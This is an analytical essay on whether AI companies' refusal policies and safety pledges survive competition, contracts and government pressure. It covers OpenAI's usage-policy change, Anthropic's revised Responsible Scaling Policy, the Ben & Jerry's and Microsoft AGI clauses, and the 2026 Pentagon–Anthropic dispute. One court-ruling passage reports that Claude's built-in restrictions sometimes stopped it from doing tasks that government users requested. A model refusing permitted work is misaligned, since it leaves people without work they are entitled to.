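Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January, OpenAI published a shorter policy. It prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and listed developing or using weapons as an example, but left out "military and warfare". The Intercept, a news site, reported the omission two days later.

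OpenAI first explained that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, since ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. It then added that some national security uses fit its mission, and mentioned its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on securing open-source software. A few days later, Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said many people had read the old policy as a blanket ban that also ruled out uses they considered beneficial.

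The second explanation is partly reasonable, because a ban on everything military would also stop an army from using ChatGPT to translate a maintenance manual. But OpenAI could have written an exception for such uses and kept the ban on warfare. Its new rule depends on what counts as harming others, which leaves OpenAI much more room for interpretation than a rule about who the customer is.

Within a year of loosening its policy, in December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that defend American forces against drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive and consistent with its policies. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", and a broader agreement followed in February 2026. All of these deals would have been very hard to reconcile with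 the old policy.

SB 53 would have made little difference to this episode had it existed then. A usage policy isn't a safety framework, so OpenAI would not have had to justify the change. It would, however, have had to list its general restrictions when it released its next frontier model, which would have made the deletion easier to notice.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

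Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, kept the core of the promise. It described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that held the risk to an acceptable level. It said that if the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

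The 24 February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strict standards are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Version | When Anthropic must hold back | What it says about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities | Other companies' dangerous models don't make Anthropic's acceptable |
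| May 2025 | When a dangerous model lacks adequate safeguards, with interim measures possible | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | In two situations that depend on rivals | Unilateral restraint could make the world less safe |

Both situations in the 2026 version concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy doesn't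 require a delay when several developers are close together and one of them is careless or secretive, which seems much more likely than either of the other situations.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). But any company has that freedom, and a commitment device is supposed to limit it.

According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new framework adds requirements to publish a risk report every three to six months and to maintain a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments". Another April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. These measures make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing and give the trustees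 information they previously lacked, but they don't prevent Anthropic from releasing a model.

No legal penalty backed Anthropic's pause promise in February 2026, although SB 53 was in force. Anthropic states in a footnote that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the act did not require it to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the act had covered the policy, Anthropic would still have complied, because it published the new text and its reasons on the day the change took effect.

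The main consequence was a loss of trust. Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. But the old promise had some effect while it lasted. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre in Oxford and London, notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

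Smaller revisions had already loosened the policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below, but it dropped this promise in March 2025. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for dangerous models, which no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic had a sensible argument that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users rather than a few thieves. But because it revised the standard just before having to meet it, outsiders have little reason to believe that the standard constrained it.

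In 2024 Anthropic also admitted four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its safety framework, including finishing one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. Few companies volunteer such details, and a heavy fine for each lapse might have discouraged Anthropic from doing so.

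### If rivals carry on regardless

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all cited competition as a reason to limit their promises. Anthropic, which has developed the argument furthest, says the risk to the world depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while the others continued, it argues, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

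A small game theory example shows why a conditional promise can work better than an unconditional one. Each pair of invented numbers below gives an outcome's value to the developer, then to its rival.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the developer promises to hold back whatever the rival does, the rival gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing, so it races and the developer gets 0. If the developer instead promises to hold back only if the rival does, the rival gets 1 by racing and 3 by holding back. The rival then has a good reason to hold back, and both end up with 3.

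This works only if the rival believes the promise and the developer can see what the rival is doing. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Its second condition also requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so a single reckless company can release Anthropic from the commitment. Similar clauses elsewhere mean that the same company can release other developers too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google's safety framework likewise says that its adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

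Critics answer that a promise with this exception fails in the circumstances that made people want it. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it rejected this excuse in a footnote to its first policy. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it said that danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same danger. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the promise before finding out whether keeping it would have influenced anyone. Mowshowitz asks why any other developer should make a commitment if Anthropic can't.

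The critics have a stronger case about refusals of particular uses than about pauses in training. A company that stops developing models may eventually have nothing to sell and no influence, but one that refuses to supply a surveillance programme keeps the rest of its business and still has advanced models to study. The customer may find another supplier, but perhaps a worse or more expensive one, and after some delay. If every developer reasons that somebody else will take the contract, the customer can choose among all of them. The argument from competition could also justify dropping almost any refusal, since there will nearly always be a rival willing to do what a refusal policy forbids.

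### How many promises companies keep

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limitations. There was no penalty for breaking these promises and no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

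Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence that each company met each indicator in documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

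| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average score was about 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 per cent is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 66.7 per cent.

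These scores are a poor measure of how many promises the companies broke. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Security teams have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their models. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they met most of those indicators automatically. The study did not try to establish what the companies would have done without the commitments.

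Two of the indicators directly concern refusal policies. Every company except Apple had published a list of inappropriate uses for its models, but only Google and Inflection provided enough evidence that they gave the teams responsible for preventing misuse adequate resources or authority.

Later promises had an equally mixed record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined them afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies had missed the deadline. This count is easier to verify than the White House scores, because anyone can check whether a document exists by a certain date. It doesn't measure whether the 12 companies followed their frameworks, and nobody seems to have made a comparable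 count for refusals.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is voluntary. It tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement that could cause severe harm. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework called for. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

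In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It states that it is designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws and that it is the company's official framework under SB 53. It also serves as OpenAI's public summary of its safety measures under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law.

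The new document is narrower than the Preparedness Framework, which has no computing threshold. It applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend on how much computing power went into training them. It also borrows California's measure of severe harm, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Much of its language is permissive. For example, OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts, and it describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The one firm rule is that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

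The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is not among the three categories OpenAI tracks in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI added the subject because European rules require developers to consider it. But the document sets no risk tiers for manipulation, so there is no limit that anyone could enforce. It says that monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing beforehand.

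OpenAI can also revise the document quite easily. Its lawyers oversee the process, and they present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for its approval. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the longest delay that SB 53 allows. Anthropic promises to publish changes to its voluntary policy by the day they take effect.

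Both companies have put their legal obligations in one document and their more ambitious promises in another. This is a predictable response to a law that penalizes a company for breaking its framework but lets the company write it. Every extra promise in the legal document adds a way to incur a penalty, so the company's lawyers will want to keep it short and vague. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so a company could still be penalized for falsely claiming to follow its voluntary framework. But it could openly abandon that framework without having to give the public a justification.

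Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a precise goal, specify what evidence would show that a company had met it, and require the company to publish that evidence. These changes would make a broken promise easier to detect, but a company could still withdraw the promise before breaking it. Legislators would have to address this by setting minimum standards or by requiring notice before a company weakens its framework, as OpenAI's agreement with California requires for changes to the nonprofit's control. Even a few weeks' notice would give employees, customers and officials time to object while the old promise still applied.

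## Contract terms meant to outlast a sale or a change of partner

A company can withdraw a published pledge on its own, but it normally needs the other side's agreement to get out of a contract. Some founders have therefore tried to protect their principles by contract when they sold their company or took a large partner's money. How well this works depends on who else must agree before the promise can be dropped.

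### How a contract locks in a promise

To hold a developer to its refusal policy, a contract must give someone other than the developer the right to sue and define breach in terms a judge can apply. A court must also be able to order a remedy that matters to the developer, and the two signatories must not be able to cancel the promise by mutual agreement.

That last condition is the hardest to meet, because contract law normally lets the parties to a contract change it. Suppose a developer sells a police force access to its model on condition that the force doesn't use it to identify demonstrators. If the police later offer to pay more for an exception and the developer agrees, the two can amend the contract without breaching it. The demonstrators have no say, because they aren't parties to the contract. A usage limit in a defence contract has the same weakness if the developer and the government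 are the only parties.

Giving a third party rights can fix this. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended that. The parties can usually still change the promise until the outsider agrees to it or relies on it, so a careful drafter also requires the outsider's signature on any amendment. The police contract could name a civil liberties group, let it sue, and make any exception invalid without its consent. A group that cared about demonstrators would be much harder to pay off than the third party in Schelling's example.

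An independent board can do a similar job from inside the company. It can also judge cases that nobody foresaw when drafting the contract. But the contract has to protect the board's members from dismissal and let them go to court when the owner ignores them.

The financial penalty for breaching even a well-drafted contract may be small. American courts refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish, and they let parties fix damages in advance only as a reasonable estimate of the loss. The civil liberties group would lose no money if the police identified demonstrators, so it would need an injunction. In the inequality between pressures and devices, third-party rights raise C, the cost of a formal change, and p, the chance of enforcement, much more than they raise L, the penalty for a breach.

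### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

The fullest test of such terms comes from the 2000 sale of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its left-wing activism, to the consumer goods group Unilever. Unilever (2000) put the price at $43.60 a share, or $326 million. The merger agreement is public because co-founder Ben Cohen attached it to a court filing, *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

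The agreement created a board of eleven. Seven members were independent directors, who would nominate their own successors. Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, would choose only one member, and the other seats would go to the chief executive and two nominees of an outside firm. Conopco promised to elect the independent directors' nominees, and not to remove any of those directors unless a majority of them asked it to in writing.

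This board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the essential integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged that it would be inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and had the final word on the annual business plan. The agreement also bound the parties' successors. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board was permanent and that Unilever couldn't just "run out the clock", according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief by the company's former directors and the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

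The arrangement had a serious flaw. Unilever's subsidiary made these promises to Ben & Jerry's, then became its sole owner when the sale closed. The drafters partly dealt with this by letting other people enforce particular promises.

| Promise | Who else could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Stay in Vermont for five years, keep the "liveable wage" policy, and pay for a $5 million fund for socially minded businesses | Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, two directors from before the sale, acting jointly |
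| Make a one-time gift of at least $5 million to the foundation | The foundation |
| Not remove independent directors against their colleagues' wishes | Anyone on the board just before the breach |
| Elect the people the independent directors nominate | The same directors, or the rejected nominee |
| Leave the social mission and the brand to the board | Nobody |

Conopco had to pay Morgan and Furman's reasonable legal costs if they sued in good faith. The parties also couldn't change a promise that an outsider could enforce unless that person signed. When they revised the terms of the business fund in July 2000, they added a form for Morgan and Furman to sign.

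The promise about the mission had none of this protection, although it was the reason for having an independent board. The agreement set damages of $11.9 million for certain breaches by Ben & Jerry's before the sale closed, but specified no damages for neglecting the mission afterwards.

### Sales in the occupied territories

The arrangement lasted two decades without a public breakdown. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israel's settlements in east Jerusalem and the occupied West Bank. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli side of the business to a local firm that planned to keep supplying the West Bank, using the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic, according to Value the Markets' *Jerry quits Ben & Jerry's*. Unilever had in effect licensed a use of the brand that the board had refused.

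Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. Unilever answered that it had the right to make the deal and that the deal had already closed. In August 2022 a federal judge declined to block the deal, finding that Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge ruled this way even though the merger agreement contained a clause accepting that any breach would cause such harm, so similar wording may not guarantee a developer an injunction.

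The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Fortune (2024). According to the former directors' brief, Unilever again agreed to respect the board's authority over the social mission, and agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers. After the deal, the ice cream stayed on sale in the settlements.

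### The second lawsuit and the new owner

The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board if it went ahead. Another blocked post, planned for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, was about the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change. The directors also accused Unilever of forcing out a chief executive who cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring the company and said he had resigned voluntarily. Jerry Greenfield, the other founder, quit in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence.

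In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within ten days Magnum adopted new rules on who could serve on the Ben & Jerry's board. These included a nine-year limit that counted years already served, and a code of conduct that let Magnum review devices directors used for its business. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

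Magnum says that the directors became ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). The directors reply that disqualifying someone is the same as removing them. Magnum had changed the company's bylaws rather than the merger agreement, which would have required other people's consent to amend.

Magnum also alleges that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and no court has settled the matter. Whoever is right, an owner has few remedies for a director's bad behavior when the board picks its own successors and the owner can't dismiss them. The directors say Magnum should have taken its evidence to the rest of the board, which had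 the power to request a director's removal.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, as Stempel reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. The directors had argued that somebody must be able to sue for Ben & Jerry's, and that if only the owner or the chief executive it chose could do so, the owner would have to sue itself. Castel acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue, but he held that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). Because the ruling was about who may sue, it didn't settle whether Unilever had censored anyone.

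Five days later the company named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*) that the appointments were improper and part of an attempt to undermine the social mission. A company spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement requires.

### What the contract secured

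The contract did have some effect. In their brief, the former directors say that the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and adopted standards against genetically modified ingredients, and that Unilever paid the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. These are one side's claims, and Unilever may have accepted some of the decisions because they suited the brand. Still, the subsidiary fought Unilever in court twice, which an ordinary subsidiary could hardly have done.

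The claims that survived the August ruling concern promises with a definite content and somebody entitled to enforce them. The directors can pursue missed payments under the 2022 settlement on their own behalf, and can challenge the new eligibility rules. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant, so the spin-off didn't extinguish these claims. But even if the court awarded the whole disputed $2.5 million and all ten years of payments to Canaan Fair Trade, the total would be

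$2.5 million + (10 × $2 million) = $22.5 million.

Magnum sells roughly €8 billion of ice cream a year, so this is a minor expense.

The promise most like a refusal policy was the least effective. The Ben & Jerry's board could refuse to license the trademark for a purpose it disapproved of, but it couldn't sue on the company's behalf when the owner went ahead anyway. An AI developer selling itself to a larger company could avoid this mistake by giving its independent directors an explicit right to sue over prohibited uses, with their legal costs paid. The Ben & Jerry's drafters knew how to write such a term, since they had given Morgan and Furman a right to sue with their costs paid. The developer would also need to stop the buyer from changing the qualifications for directors.

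### Google's reported promises to DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis later said in interviews that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders don't know how it defined those uses, how long the ban was to last or who could enforce it.

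Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board. Later accounts describe a single meeting, in 2015. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the agreement is still in force. DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one.

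The military condition seems to have faded as DeepMind became part of Google's main business. Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups in 2023. In 2024, TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. Google's 2018 pledge against AI weapons still stood then, but Google dropped it in 2025 with Hassabis's public support. The Pentagon soon adopted Gemini, Google DeepMind's model.

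This is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban on military use. The condition may have expired, or the founders may have waived it. Google may also read it as covering only the technology that DeepMind owned in 2014, or it may never have been a binding term. If it was binding, the founders who had sold the company were the natural people to enforce it, but they had become Google employees. Unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, they also had no published agreement that outsiders could compare with Google's conduct.

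### Microsoft and the AGI clause

The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, was in effect a promise to refuse OpenAI's most powerful technology to its largest investor. OpenAI said in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. It later said on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI.

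The Charter's definition of AGI is too vague for a contract worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a 2024 report by The Information that an undisclosed 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A judge could apply that test more easily, but it has little to do with danger. It also meant that Microsoft wouldn't lose access until OpenAI's systems could generate those profits.

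| Date | What reaching AGI would change | Who decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI offers Microsoft only "pre-AGI" technology | Not stated in the announcement | Published by OpenAI |
| 2023 | Microsoft has no rights to AGI | OpenAI's board, subject to a profit test | Exclusion published, profit test only reported |
| October 2025 | Microsoft keeps models and products through 2032 even after AGI, but may lose research methods early | OpenAI, with an independent panel to verify | Published by both companies |
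| February 2026 | The same | The same | Joint statement |
| April 2026 | Apparently nothing | Nobody | Published summary, full contract not public |

(A change in January 2025 let OpenAI use other companies' data centres more freely, but left the AGI terms in place.)

The October 2025 version shows how a renegotiation can strengthen one part of a promise while removing most of another. It used an independent panel to make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI just to escape its obligations. But it also let Microsoft keep access to the finished models after a declaration, and that access was most of what the original clause had withheld. Only Microsoft's rights to the confidential methods behind the models, and some commercial terms, still depended on the panel.

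The companies removed the rest on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the new agreement would bring certainty and flexibility. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Willison infers from this that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone.

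The trade freed Microsoft from worrying that a declaration would cut off its technology or income, and it gave OpenAI new ways to reach customers. The clause was supposed to benefit humanity, but no one except OpenAI itself had to sign on humanity's behalf. The nonprofit could have insisted on keeping the clause, though nearly all its directors also sat on the board of the company that wanted the deal.

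If Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 comes true, Microsoft's licence will cover the system like any other model under the 2026 terms. The 2023 terms would have allowed OpenAI's board to withhold it from Microsoft, provided that the system passed the reported profit test.

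## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses in 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to waive two limits on how the American military could use Claude, and threatened the rest of the company's business if it refused. Only the Pentagon wanted this change, whereas both OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted to drop the AGI clause. Anthropic refused, which makes this the most direct test so far of whether a refusal policy can survive government pressure.

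### Anthropic's earlier defence work

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in the first of Anthropic's two lawsuits. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

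Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for military customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. Both prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

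### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

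Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law wasn't written to address what AI made possible. A more reliable model could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but not the objection to surveillance, which Anthropic publicly called a violation of fundamental rights.

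Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated as a danger to national security a company that the second treated as essential to it.

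On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia, which sells to the military, from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on.

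The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic meanwhile promised to keep supplying its models so that soldiers wouldn't lose them during major combat operations.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). It needed two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, one of which requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

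| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A procurement law first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk that justifies exclusion | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation and both orders | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
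| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The private negotiations had been respectful, and nobody in the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the press. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it, and that the company didn't meet the law's definition of a risk. She reasoned that officials who feared sabotage were unlikely to have kept negotiating a contract or discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

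This was a limited victory for refusal policies. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for its restrictions and stopped the government from punishing it across the whole economy, but she did not give it a right to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, and Lin stated explicitly in her March injunction that the Pentagon didn't have to use Claude.

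The Washington court read the 2018 law much more broadly. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), by the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the majority did not require a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" in shaping what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

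On that reading, a trained refusal can be grounds for excluding a developer, even if the developer is open about it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, and Anthropic had been honest about its limits. She warned that the next vendor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

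Going into December 2026, Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. The Washington designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling bars the wider measures, so civilian agencies can buy Claude and defence contractors can use it in their other business.

### What refusing cost

The contract at stake was small compared with the threatened penalty. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss in one year was

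$2 billion ÷ $200 million = 10

times the most Anthropic could have earned from its two-year Pentagon agreement. The estimate comes from a company that was asking for an injunction and had every reason to make the harm sound large, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government offered nothing to rebut it.

The losses Anthropic documented are smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked about the consequences of dealing with Anthropic, and investors raised similar worries. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. But the government argued in San Francisco that Anthropic's federal contracts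 had not ended, and Lin attributed their continuation to her injunction. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Anthropic also had to tell prospective stockholders about the dispute. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks in the company's share-offering documents. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports the company's warning that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company expects its stance on safety may also bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

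Investors still raised Anthropic's valuation by more than half between May and November. They may have judged that demand for Claude mattered far more than the defence business. But the injunction had been in force since March, so the valuations are weak evidence of what Hegseth's original order would have done. Anthropic might have lost far more by refusing if Lin had ruled the other way in the first month.

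### Why a vendor should not decide

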